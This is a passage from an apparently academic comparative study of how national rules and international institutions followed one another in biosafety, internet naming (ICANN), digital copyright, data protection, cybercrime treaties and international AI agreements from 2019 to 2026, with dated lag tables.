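The American lag of over 23 years runs from rules for laboratories to a treaty on trade. Counting from the Coordinated Framework, the first American policy on products in fields and markets, shortens it to between 13 and 17 years. Both figures measure how long other countries took to make the treaty. The United States has never joined the treaty, so its own lag is still growing, and it reached fifty years in June 2026 if counted from the NIH Guidelines.

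The negative lags are probably better evidence of cause than those in aviation, where Britain and Australia legislated within months of signing. Countries such as Kenya had years to legislate without the treaty but did not. The Protocol then gave them a reason to act, because it requires each member to name an authority to receive notices and decide on imports. The Convention on Biological Diversity had required members to control these risks since 1993. If that duty counts as the first international step, even South Africa's Act came more than three years after it.

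Imports may have mattered as much as the treaty, since more countries were facing shipments of modified seed and grain by then. The two pressures are hard to separate, and aid money probably added to both. The treaty did shape the content of the new laws, because governments drafted their frameworks with the Protocol's procedure in front of them. In its 1986 paper, UNIDO had expected less developed countries to build on principles from American, British and Japanese law, but many started instead from a treaty that the United States had not joined.

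## Internet names and addresses, from US contracts to ICANN

The US government controlled the internet's system of names and addresses for decades through contracts, without a law from Congress on how to run it. In 1997 a group of engineers tried to move the system to an international arrangement, with help from two UN agencies. The US government instead backed a private corporation in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). It ended its oversight in 2016. Laws on what people do online, such as copyright and cybercrime laws, have a separate history.

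### Why someone has to keep the list

Every device on the internet needs a unique number, its Internet Protocol (IP) address, so that other devices can send it data. People find such numbers hard to remember, so the *domain name system* translates names into them. In 2016, for example, the website of GAO, the agency that audits the American government for Congress, had the name www.gao.gov and the address 161.203.16.77.

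GAO's legal opinion *Department of Commerce* (2016) explains how the system translates names into addresses. In the name gao.gov, the top-level domain is .gov, at the right-hand end. When someone types the name into a browser, a query generally goes to one of 13 root servers, which replies with the location of the server for .gov. That server gives the location of the one for gao.gov, and so on until the browser reaches the website. All the root servers use the same *root zone file*, a public list of the top-level domains and their operators. By 2016 there were over 1,400 of these domains, including country codes such as .ca for Canada.

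Numeric addresses are also distributed through a hierarchy. ICANN gives large blocks to five regional registries. The registries divide these among internet service providers, which assign addresses to customers.

Names and numbers only work if they are unique, so someone has to coordinate both lists. If two root files gave .com to different operators, the same name could lead to two different websites. No law makes a computer use the official file, and from 1996 a few companies ran rival systems with their own top-level domains, which only a fraction of users could see. A name is of little use if most people's computers can't find it, so whoever edits the official file has great power over the internet even without legal authority.

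### Contracts without a statute

The Defense Department launched the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, in 1969. Jon Postel, a graduate student in Los Angeles, kept the list of its names and numbers under a contract with the department's research agency. He continued after moving to the University of Southern California, and the work became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which had no legal existence of its own.

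The National Science Foundation, which paid for the main research network, took over the civilian side in 1991–92. On 31 December 1992 it signed an agreement with a company called Network Solutions to register names under .com, .org and .net. The foundation paid for this at first, but in 1995 it let the company charge $50 a year for each name.

Network Solutions had a monopoly on names that businesses badly wanted. It invoked its policy on name disputes 166 times in the last five months of 1995 and 905 times in 1997. According to a letter to Congress from the Department of Commerce (1999), foreign governments complained that the United States had created and controlled the monopoly.

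An earlier review, GAO's *Department of Commerce* (2000), found that control of the main root server was not based on any statute or international agreement. Each agency had relied on its general powers, such as the foundation's mandate to support the use of computers, and a federal court accepted this in 1999. Congress had legislated only on narrower points. In 1992 it allowed commercial traffic on the foundation's network, and in 1998 it barred the foundation from spending more money on administering names.

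### The plan of 1996–97

In May 1996 Postel proposed up to 50 new registries to compete with Network Solutions, each with up to three top-level domains. Many engineers disliked the plan. That September, IANA and the Internet Society, a non-profit association, organised an International Ad Hoc Committee to find a better one. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization, both UN agencies, took part.

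The committee proposed seven new top-level domains. Registrars around the world would compete to sell names in all seven, using a shared database. Their consortium would have its headquarters in Switzerland. Anyone who registered a name would have to accept mediation and arbitration if a trademark owner objected. The committee put its proposals in a memorandum of understanding, which ICANNWiki's *gTLD-MoU* dates to 28 February 1997. Governments and companies could sign it, and the ITU would hold its text as depositary.

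Signatories met at the ITU in Geneva from 29 April to 1 May. The ITU's secretary-general, Pekka Tarjanne, told them that binding agreements had become too slow for the industry. In *Internet Governance*, Tarjanne (1997) called the new method "voluntary multilateralism", in which parties that wanted a solution would sign first and work out the details later, so that opponents could not stall the talks. He also mentioned criticism that the committee had worked hastily and without governments, and might lack legitimacy.

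Tarjanne's own position was open to the same criticism. In the ITU's *Secretary-General's Remarks* (1997), he told member states in June that he had taken the initiative in agreeing to be depositary. They had yet to decide what role the ITU should play in such agreements, so it was not clear that they supported the plan.

### Washington's policy papers

On 1 July 1997 President Clinton directed the secretary of commerce to privatise the domain name system. In February 1998 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published a proposed federal regulation, *Improvement of Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), known as the Green Paper. It proposed a new non-profit corporation, and proposed that the American government add up to five top-level domains in the meantime.

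NTIA received more than 650 comments, many from abroad. Some objected to an American corporation, and others thought awarding the new domains would strengthen American dominance. NTIA dropped the binding parts of its proposal and in June issued a policy statement, *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), known as the White Paper, which "does not itself have the force and effect of law".

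In the White Paper, NTIA kept the plan for a private corporation to manage names and addresses. Governments and intergovernmental organisations could advise but were not to take part in management. The corporation was to have its headquarters in the United States, where the existing staff worked, and board members from around the world.

The Commerce Department later said it had thought the Geneva plan relied too heavily on international governmental bodies and had too little support from business. This is the winning side's account, but Tarjanne's remarks suggest that the plan did have a legitimacy problem. Its supporters also couldn't carry it out alone. Network Solutions kept the master copy of the root file under its agreement with the American government, and ordinary users could reach the seven new domains only if they were in that file. NTIA decided to add no new domains for the time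 being and leave the question to the new corporation.

The ITU's members soon accepted that they would not be in charge. At their conference in Minneapolis that autumn, they adopted *Resolution 102* (1998), in which they described the discussions on managing names and addresses as led by the private sector and told the secretary-general to take an active part.

### What kind of body ICANN is

Postel submitted ICANN's founding documents on 2 October 1998 and died two weeks later. ICANN faced four rival proposals. On 25 November the Commerce Department recognised ICANN in a memorandum of understanding, which gave it the job of designing and testing the transfer of the system to private hands.

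ICANN is a non-profit corporation under California law. Its original design gave half the elected seats on the board to organisations concerned with names, numbers and technical protocols, and the other half to ordinary members. Governments advise it through a committee on which the United States has a seat like any other country.

ICANN makes rules through contracts. A company that wanted to sell .com names had to get ICANN's accreditation and sign an agreement to apply its policies, including any it adopted on trademark disputes. The seller then wrote those policies into its contracts with customers. A shopkeeper in Norway who registers a .com name therefore accepts ICANN's rules without any Norwegian law on the matter, whereas ICAO's standards apply to an airline through its own country's regulations.

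For its first 18 years, however, ICANN depended on the US government. When it planned to charge registrars a dollar a year for each name, the Commerce Department urged it to drop the fee and to open its board meetings to the public. The department also had to approve every change to the root file.

### The World Summit and the Internet Governance Forum

Other governments challenged this arrangement at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference that met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Brazil, China and Iran were among those wanting governments to share control. A few months before the Tunis meeting, the United States announced it would keep its role in approving changes to the root file. The European Union then also asked for a larger role for governments.

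In Tunis, the governments left ICANN and the American contract in place. They called for "enhanced cooperation" that would let governments act on an equal footing on public policy for the internet, but did not agree on what this meant in practice. They also asked the UN secretary-general to convene an Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners could discuss internet policy. The forum first met in Athens in 2006. It has a secretariat and a mandate but cannot make binding decisions.

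Some governments kept trying to give the ITU more authority. At a conference in Dubai in December 2012, 89 states signed a revision of the ITU's telecommunications treaty, and 55 did not sign that day. The United States led the opposition to references to the internet, which critics saw as an opening for government control.

### The end of the American contract

On 14 March 2014, NTIA announced that it would hand over its role. It asked ICANN to collect a proposal from the internet's users and operators, and ruled out any plan that would put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in charge. ICANN's board delivered the proposal two years later.

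Until then, an operator applied to ICANN to change its entry in the root file. ICANN processed the request and sent it to NTIA, which checked that ICANN had followed its procedures but did not judge the content. NTIA then authorised Verisign, which by then maintained the file, to make the change. The proposal removed NTIA from this process and gave the internet community new ways to hold ICANN to account.

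Some members of Congress opposed the transfer, and a spending ban blocked it until the end of September 2016. Four members asked GAO whether the transfer would unconstitutionally give away government property. GAO thought it unlikely that the root file or the domain name system was government property, since nobody seemed to have an exclusive right to either. But it acknowledged that the government would give up a role it had played "in some form for nearly 50 years".

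According to the Congressional Research Service's *Should the U.S. Relinquish Its Authority Over the Internet Domain Name System?*, Congress did not renew the ban. A federal court in Texas refused to stop the transfer. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, as Strickling (2016) announced that day in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*. Nineteen days later, NTIA stopped requiring Verisign to get its approval for changes. ICANN remained a California corporation, so it was still subject to American courts and antitrust law.

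### The review of 2025

On 17 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the conclusions of its twenty-year review of the World Summit's results. In its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent forum of the United Nations and asked the secretary-general to propose stable funding for it. The forum had grown from an annual meeting into a network with more than 170 national, regional and youth versions.

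Governments agreed once more that companies, engineers and campaigners should share in governing the internet, but they gave the forum no power to make rules. It is to set up a dialogue among governments, with the others taking part. The Government of Albania, which helped lead the negotiations, says the agreement was adopted by consensus, while Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports significant reservations from several delegations.

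### How to count the case

Measuring a lag between national rules and international institutions requires a binding national rule, and this case doesn't have a good candidate. The White Paper had no legal force. The closest thing to a rule is the 1992 agreement between the National Science Foundation and Network Solutions. Like the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, it rested on an agency's funding, but it bound only one company. In that respect it is closer to Canada's takeover of its uranium deposits than to a general rule. However, everyone who wanted a .com name had to accept Network Solutions' terms.

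ICANN is also a doubtful example of an international institution. It has staff and a worldwide mandate, but governments are not its members, and until October 2016 it worked under a contract with the US government. The case is therefore best coded as US control without a binding national rule, followed by a private body with worldwide reach. This leaves no lag to measure between a national rule and an international institution, so the case neither supports nor contradicts the claim that national rules come first.

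If the 1992 agreement counts as a national rule, every lag is positive:

| International step | Date | Lag from the 1992 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum with the ITU as depositary | 28 February 1997 | +4 years 2 months |
| United States recognises ICANN | 25 November 1998 | +5 years 11 months |
| Governments' agreement in Tunis | November 2005 | +12 years 11 months |
| American contract ends | 1 October 2016 | +23 years 9 months |
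| Internet Governance Forum made permanent | 17 December 2025 | +32 years 11½ months |

These lags would be longer if counted from the earlier defence contracts, but GAO found that key contract documents from the 1970s to the 1990s were missing, so the exact difference is unknown.

The order reverses if ICANN counts as an international institution and the agreement does not count as a rule, because ICANN began work before Congress had passed any law on running the system. The result also depends on NTIA's decision to drop its proposed regulation. If NTIA had issued a binding rule in June 1998 instead of the White Paper, the national rule would have come five months before ICANN's recognition.

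The order is probably clearer for the typical country, because most countries joined a system that Postel was already running for the American government. Any national law on domain names is therefore likely to have come later. By 1998 there were more than 200 country codes, run by governments or by private bodies with government consent, and NTIA accepted each government's authority over its own code.

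## Copyright, data protection and cybercrime on the internet

Congress never passed a law on how to run the domain name system, but governments have passed many on what people do online. Some of these laws came before international treaties and others came after. On digital copyright, the US government negotiated two treaties in December 1996, and Congress implemented them 22 months later with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). On data protection, meaning rules on collecting and using information about people, a German state and then Sweden passed laws in the early 1970s. A European treaty followed in 1981, and Britain passed a law in 1984 so that it could join. On cybercrime, the United States had a statute 17 years before the first treaty. By December 2026, a worldwide treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024 had three of the 40 ratifications it needed.

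### The American copyright plan, 1995–96

In 1993 a Clinton administration working group led by Bruce Lehman, the commissioner of patents and trademarks, began holding hearings on copyright and computer networks. It published its final report, known as the White Paper, in September 1995, and bills based on it reached both houses of Congress the same month.

The bills would have given copyright owners a new right over digital transmissions and penalised anyone who falsified the copyright information attached to a work. They would also have banned devices and services that could break the technical locks on copyrighted works. Such a ban covers a program that unscrambles a film on a disc, even if the buyer only wants to copy a short clip for a class.

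Record companies, film studios and publishers liked the bills, but libraries, universities, computer makers and telephone companies did not. The newsletter of the Association of College & Research Libraries reported fears that the ban would cover video recorders and even computers. Talks on whether online services should pay for their customers' infringements had also stalled. In *The Copyright Grab*, the law professor Samuelson called the plan a giveaway to the copyright industry that would end readers' rights to browse, lend and make private copies of digital works.

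From the start, the administration pursued its plan both in Congress and in Geneva, the home of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), according to *Summary of International Copyright and IP Activities* (Jaszi 2001), a briefing written in mid-1996. The administration released the White Paper in Washington and Geneva at the same time, and in November 1995, with the bills still pending, it submitted treaty language to WIPO. It is often said that the administration went to Geneva after Congress turned the plan down, and Eurozine's *The genie in the information bottle* tells the story roughly this way.

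The treaty became more important as the bills faltered. In an interview published in June 1996, Lehman said that new treaties might need legislation to implement them, which would give the administration "a sort of second bite of the apple". Jaszi warned that the groups that had blocked the bills could then oppose the treaties in Geneva and the Senate.

WIPO began work on updating the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, in 1989, according to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 105-25*. The original aim was to make clear that the Convention protected computer programs and databases. The United States added most of the internet topics later, working closely with the European Union.

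### The treaties of December 1996

The Geneva conference lasted from 2 to 20 December 1996. The most disputed proposal concerned temporary copies. A computer has to copy a web page into its memory to display it, so a rule treating every such copy as a possible infringement could have made reading online depend on the copyright owner's permission. Negotiators deleted the wording at the last moment, after lobbying by telephone companies, internet providers and free speech advocates (Schiesel, 1996, *Global Agreement Reached To Widen Law On Copyright*, The New York Times). They also dropped a separate treaty on databases.

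Samuelson told the newspaper that, before this pressure, the American delegation "was trying to do an end run around Congress". The evidence mostly supports her. Lehman had described the strategy himself, and the delegation had revived the idea on temporary copies after members of Congress objected to it. Lehman replied that the treaties gave international recognition to rights already in American law. That was a fair description of the rights to copy and distribute works, but not of the ban on lock-breaking devices, which the stalled bills would have added.

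| Proposal | Bills of 1995 | Treaties of 1996 | DMCA, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right over online transmission | Yes | Yes | No new right; the government relied on existing ones |
| Ban on lock-breaking devices | Yes | General duty to protect locks | Yes |
| Penalties for falsifying copyright information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary copies as possible infringements | Not in the bills, though in line with the White Paper | Deleted | No general rule |
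| Limits on the liability of online services | No | No | Yes |

The device ban is the hardest item to trace to the treaties. Their final text requires "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against circumvention and does not mention devices. Samuelson read this as leaving countries free to ban the act of breaking a lock without banning devices. Mihály Ficsor, a WIPO official who was at the Geneva negotiations, disputes her reading in *Only once more and then marry Christmas and happy new year* (2009), a post on Barry Sookman's blog. He argues that people break locks at home, where the law can hardly reach them, so protection is adequate only if it stops the sale of the tools. He adds that the American, European, African and Latin American proposals all covered devices. Delegates argued only about whether lock-breaking had to be a banned tool's "primary" purpose or its "sole"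 purpose.

Ficsor also points out that Samuelson was not at the conference, but that matters little for interpreting a treaty. His point about the proposals is stronger. However, the negotiators removed the devices from the text in informal talks, so we cannot establish their reasons from the official records. If Samuelson is right, Congress could have complied with the treaties without passing the device ban that opponents of the 1995 bills had fought, and the treaties gave the administration an opportunity to get the ban passed more than an obligation to do so.

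### From the treaties to national copyright law

The United States signed both treaties on 12 April 1997. That July the White House (1997) asked the Senate to approve them, noting that some provisions needed legislation. The Senate agreed on 21 October 1998, and a week later President Clinton signed the DMCA, describing it in his signing statement as implementing the two treaties (Clinton, 1998). The Act also limited the liability of online services, the subject on which the 1996 talks had stalled. The treaties led Congress to take up the subject again, but passing the law still required a domestic bargain.

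The treaties were adopted 22 months before the DMCA, so the lag is negative. By the strict count it is positive, because the WIPO Copyright Treaty entered into force on 6 March 2002, three years and four months after the DMCA. As with Britain's Air Navigation Act of 1920, the positive figure wrongly suggests that the national law led to the treaty.

Congress passed its first copyright act in 1790, long before computers, so the count has to start from a law written for digital networks. An earlier candidate is the No Electronic Theft Act of December 1997, which made some free sharing of copyrighted works a crime. Congress passed it because a court had dismissed charges against a student whose bulletin board offered free software, not because of the treaties. Counting from this Act changes the American lag to minus 12 months.

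Other governments took longer. The European Union passed a directive in May 2001, but the EU and 16 of its members deposited their ratifications of the treaties only on 14 December 2009, according to *Invitation to Canada to join the international community* (Ficsor, 2009). Canada signed the treaties in 1997. A 2005 bill would have implemented them while departing from the American approach in several respects, according to *Slouching Toward WIPO* (Law Journal Newsletters, 2006). The bill never passed, and Parliament did not pass implementing legislation until June 2012, more than 15 years after the Geneva conference.

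### Data protection before the public internet

Data protection law began with worries about large government databases, when the internet's forerunner connected only a handful of research computers. The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in October 1970, written by Spiros Simitis, a lawyer from Greece. In *Some words for his unique contribution to the EU data protection acquis*, Papakonstantinou recalls that the Greek authorities had used paper files to persecute citizens for their politics, and supposes that this was why Simitis left Greece.

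The Hessian law created an independent commissioner, who at first supervised only the state's own public bodies. Like Connecticut's aviation law of 1911, it does not count as a national rule. Sweden passed the first national law of general scope on 11 May 1973. It required anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of people to get a licence from a new Data Inspection Board. West Germany and France followed with national laws in 1977 and 1978.

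International bodies soon followed. In 1968, two years before Hesse acted, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had asked for a study of whether the law protected privacy against new technology. On 26 September 1973, four and a half months after the Swedish law, the Council's governments adopted a recommendation on private companies' data banks. They adopted a second, on those of public bodies, in 1974.

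By the late 1970s governments also had a trade problem, because a country with strict rules might stop companies from sending personal data to a country without any. The OECD responded in September 1980 with non-binding privacy Guidelines. They set out eight principles, including that organisations should collect data only for stated purposes, keep it secure and let people see and correct what is held about them. Some of these ideas came from a 1973 American government report, so the United States influenced the international standard without having a general data protection law.

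### Convention 108 and the countries that followed it

The Council of Europe turned similar principles into a treaty, Convention 108, which opened for signature on 28 January 1981. Each member had to put the principles into its own law by the time the treaty took effect there. In return, no member could block data going to another member solely to protect privacy. A country with no data protection law had no such guarantee, and its companies could lose business.

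This worried the British government. Official committees had recommended privacy legislation in the 1970s without result, but Britain signed the Convention in May 1981 and passed its Data Protection Act on 12 July 1984. The Act's principles closely followed the Convention's. Britain ratified the Convention in 1987.

The Convention entered into force on 1 October 1985 after five ratifications. Sweden, France, Norway and West Germany already had national data protection laws. Spain ratified in January 1984 without one and did not pass one until October 1992. Kenya later followed the same order on biosafety.

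Countries with early data protection laws continued to develop them. In 1983 many West Germans objected to a census with more than 150 questions, partly because officials planned to use the answers to update local registers of residents, as IAPP's *Privacy Law and History* (2013) explains. The constitutional court halted the census and ruled that people have a right to decide how others use their personal data. The ruling was based more on the national constitution than on the Convention, and it led to stricter German laws.

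### The European Union and the United States

Convention 108 left each country to write its own version of the rules, and the versions differed enough to obstruct trade within the European Community. The EU therefore adopted a directive on 24 October 1995 that set a more detailed common standard and restricted exports of personal data to countries without adequate protection. In 1997, under Prime Minister Costas Simitis, whose brother had written the 1970 Hessian law, Greece passed its first general data protection law to comply with the directive.

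In April 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to replace the directive. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so the same text has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018. Companies can be fined up to €20 million or four per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Both EU laws count as national rules, although for Greece the directive was also an international step.

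In the United States, Congress instead passed separate laws for particular kinds of data and institutions. In October 1970, the same month as the Hessian law, it regulated credit reporting agencies' files on consumers. The Privacy Act of 1974 covered federal agencies, and later laws covered health records and children's data online. Congress did not pass a general statute for private companies, and a bill to create one, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in 2024. California passed a broad state law in 2018, and other states followed.

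American companies still had to handle European data, so the US government made a series of special arrangements with the EU, beginning in 2000, under which companies could promise to follow European-style principles. European judges struck down two of these arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. If only a general law counts, the American lag on data protection cannot be calculated, because there is no national law to date.

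### Computer crime laws

Sweden also acted early on computer crime, with a 1973 Data Act that made it an offence to read or alter computer records without permission. Florida passed a computer crime law in 1978, and Congress followed on 12 October 1984, the year after the film *WarGames* showed a teenager dialling into a military computer.

The 1984 federal law covered only unauthorised use of a computer to obtain classified information or the records of banks and credit agencies, and interference with government computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of October 1986 added computer fraud, damage to data and trafficking in passwords.

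Britain passed a law against hacking after a prosecution failed. Two men had broken into Prestel, an early online service, and reached Prince Philip's electronic mailbox. No law made hacking a crime, so prosecutors charged them with forgery, but in 1988 the House of Lords ruled that they had not committed it. The Computer Misuse Act, which became law on 29 June 1990, made unauthorised access an offence in itself.

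Nine months earlier, in September 1989, the Council of Europe had recommended a minimum list of computer offences that included unauthorised access. The British lag is negative if counted from that recommendation. But the court case is enough to explain the Act, and Parliament would probably have passed something similar without the recommendation.

### The Budapest Convention

A national law against hacking is of limited use when the hacker is abroad. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU virus spread from the Philippines to computers around the world. Philippine authorities identified a suspect but had to drop the charges because the country had no law against what he was accused of doing. The Philippine Congress passed an electronic commerce law with a hacking offence that June, too late to apply to him.

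The Council of Europe was already drafting a treaty, with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa taking part. The Convention on Cybercrime opened for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001 and entered into force on 1 July 2004. Members must criminalize a common set of acts, including illegal access, damage to data and computer fraud. Their police must be able to order the preservation of electronic evidence, and each country must run a 24-hour contact point for requests from the others.

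The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime drew on laws that many of the participating countries already had. The United States was one of these countries, and it joined in 2006 with few changes to its own law. For other countries, the Convention served as a model. The Philippines passed a much fuller cybercrime law in 2012, which borrowed many of the Convention's offences, and joined in 2018.

The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties on 2 June 2026. Recent members include Benin, Fiji, Rwanda and Vanuatu, as well as New Zealand, which had hacking laws long before it joined. Another 13 countries, among them Kenya, Malaysia and Mexico, had been invited to accede. Members have been slower to accept the new duties in a protocol on sharing electronic evidence, which opened for signature in 2022 and had 48 signatories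 but only four parties.

### The UN convention

Russia took part in preparing the Budapest Convention but was the only Council of Europe member that never signed it. Its representatives thought one article infringed on national sovereignty. A former Council official has called this a misreading, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*. Russia presented its own draft in 2016 and sent a text to the UN in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted to start work on a new treaty.

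The General Assembly adopted the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime by consensus in December 2024. It deals mainly with hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse, and with sharing electronic evidence. Russia's early proposals alarmed civil liberties groups and technology companies, and the final text is narrower than Russia wanted.

The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty* (2026) argues for the UN treaty. Getting evidence from another country can take months or years, long enough for a fraud gang to move its money and destroy its servers. Indonesia helped negotiate the treaty and signed it on 24 September 2026. It already had national rules, having passed a law on electronic transactions, including hacking offences, in 2008.

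The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The Global Initiative, a research group on organised crime, counted 72 signatory states at the start and expected the convention to reach 40 ratifications soon. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists only three ratifications, by Qatar in February 2026 and by Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that there were still only three on 4 December 2026, although 96 countries had signed. Britain, Canada, China, India and Russia had signed, but the United States had not.

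All three countries that ratified the convention rejected the clause that would let another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also refused to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying that they conflicted with Islamic law and its own legislation. Vietnam declared that the convention would apply only through Vietnamese law. Ratification therefore does not guarantee that a country's criminal law will match the treaty.

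The convention will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. Governments are already discussing a protocol to it, and Propp reports that a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one. He fears that negotiating one would give Russia another chance to promote controls on information.

### How pioneers, treaties and later adopters alternate

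In data protection and cybercrime, a few countries passed laws to deal with problems at home. Negotiators then drew on those laws to write an international text, which countries without such laws used to write their own. Pioneers later revised their rules, as the EU did in 1995 and 2016, and the new rules also spread. Copyright differed because the country that pressed hardest for the treaties had not yet passed the rules it was proposing.

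The table shows the lags from national laws to the main treaty on each subject.

| National rule | Date | Treaty | Lag to adoption or opening for signature | Lag to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, DMCA | 28 October 1998 | WIPO Copyright Treaty | −1 year 10 months | +3 years 4 months |
| EU, copyright directive | 22 May 2001 | WIPO Copyright Treaty | −4 years 5 months | +9½ months |
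| Canada, Copyright Modernization Act | 29 June 2012 | WIPO Copyright Treaty | −15 years 6 months | −10 years 4 months |
| Sweden, Data Act | 11 May 1973 | Convention 108 | +7 years 8½ months | +12 years 5 months |
| Britain, Data Protection Act | 12 July 1984 | Convention 108 | −3 years 5½ months | +1 year 2½ months |
| Spain, data protection law | 29 October 1992 | Convention 108 | −11 years 9 months | −7 years 1 month |
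| United States, first computer crime law | 12 October 1984 | Budapest Convention | +17 years 1 month | +19 years 8½ months |
| Britain, Computer Misuse Act | 29 June 1990 | Budapest Convention | +11 years 5 months | +14 years |
| Philippines, electronic commerce law | 14 June 2000 | Budapest Convention | +1 year 5 months | +4 years ½ month |

How early a country legislates depends on the subject, so a single figure for the internet would hide these differences. The United States, the technology leader throughout, passed its law 17 years before the treaty on cybercrime, but nearly two years after the treaty on copyright. Britain was a pioneer on computer crime but a follower on data protection.

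The number of ratifications these treaties require explains some of the delay before they enter into force. Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention each needed five, the WIPO Copyright Treaty needed 30, and the UN convention needs 40. Even with a threshold of five, the UN convention would not have been in force in December 2026, so its high threshold does not yet explain its delay.

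## International declarations and agreements on AI, 2019–2026

Governments agreed on their first detailed international text on AI in May 2019. By late 2026 they had added a second recommendation, a series of summit declarations, one treaty, two UN bodies and a dialogue between the United States and China. Almost none of this creates legal duties. The Council of Europe drafted the treaty and opened it for signature in September 2024. No government had ratified it by the end of 2025.

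### The OECD and UNESCO recommendations

The OECD adopted its Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence on 22 May 2019. All 36 members and six other countries, including Argentina and Brazil, backed it. Its five principles are that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent enough for people to challenge its results, work safely, and have someone accountable for it. A month later the leaders of the G20, including those of China, India and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's.

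The OECD's Recommendation, like its earlier texts on privacy and biotechnology, is not legally binding. But the Council of Europe copied the Recommendation's definition of an AI system almost word for word into its treaty, and the European Union used a very similar one in its AI Act.

In June 2020, fourteen countries and the EU founded the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat at the OECD. It ran expert working groups and had no power to make rules. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's own work on AI.

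UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, reached far more countries when its 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI on 23 November 2021. The United States took no part because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. The text is more specific than the OECD's in places. Governments agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should generally not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Members do not have to follow the recommendation, but UNESCO's constitution obliges them to put it before their own authorities within about a year and to report on what they did.

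### Hiroshima and Bletchley, 2023

Both recommendations came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and neither was aimed at the most capable general-purpose models. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, addressed those models in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. On 30 October it published the Hiroshima Process texts, which consist of eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

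The voluntary code asks developers to test a model before release, including by "red-teaming", in which testers attack the system to find its faults. It also asks them to publish the model's capabilities and limits, protect it from theft, watch for misuse after release and help users recognise AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on which companies could report how they apply the code. About twenty organisations had responded by that April, but nobody is responsible for checking what they report.

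Two days after the G7 published the code, Britain opened the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response.

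The declaration is voluntary and contains no deadlines or thresholds, but the summit had two practical results. Governments commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The full report came out in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, reached a voluntary agreement with leading companies that governments should be able to test new models before and after release.

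### The Seoul commitments

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. China joined neither the declaration nor the ministers' statement that 27 countries and the EU supported the next day.

The most specific text at Seoul was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed by sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese developer Zhipu and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris, explaining how it assesses severe risks and at what threshold it considers them intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below that threshold.

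That promise went further than anything governments had agreed, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. Like the scientists at Asilomar, the companies could make promises only about their own conduct. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, and several other signatories missed the deadline.

### The Council of Europe convention

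The first treaty devoted to AI is a framework convention on how the technology affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. The Council's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

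Members of the convention must make sure their use of AI is consistent with human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law. They have to assess the risks of AI systems, let people challenge decisions that significantly affect their rights, and consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. A conference of the members will review how the treaty works.

Negotiators disagreed about whether the convention should bind private companies, and the United States wanted it to cover mainly public bodies. Under the compromise, the convention's duties apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each member declares whether it will apply those duties to other companies or take different measures. The convention does not cover national defence or most research and development, and members need not apply it to national security activities. It would therefore do little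 to control how a company builds a frontier model, even in a country that had ratified it.

Ten parties signed on the first day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, Britain, the United States and the EU. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025 and Switzerland in March. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Three months after it has them, it takes effect on the first day of the following month.

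The convention had no ratifications by the end of 2025, so it was not in force. To enter into force by 1 December 2026, it would have needed a fifth ratification by the end of August. Any ratifications made during 2026 would appear in the Council of Europe's treaty register. Without evidence of five, the convention counts as signed but not in force.

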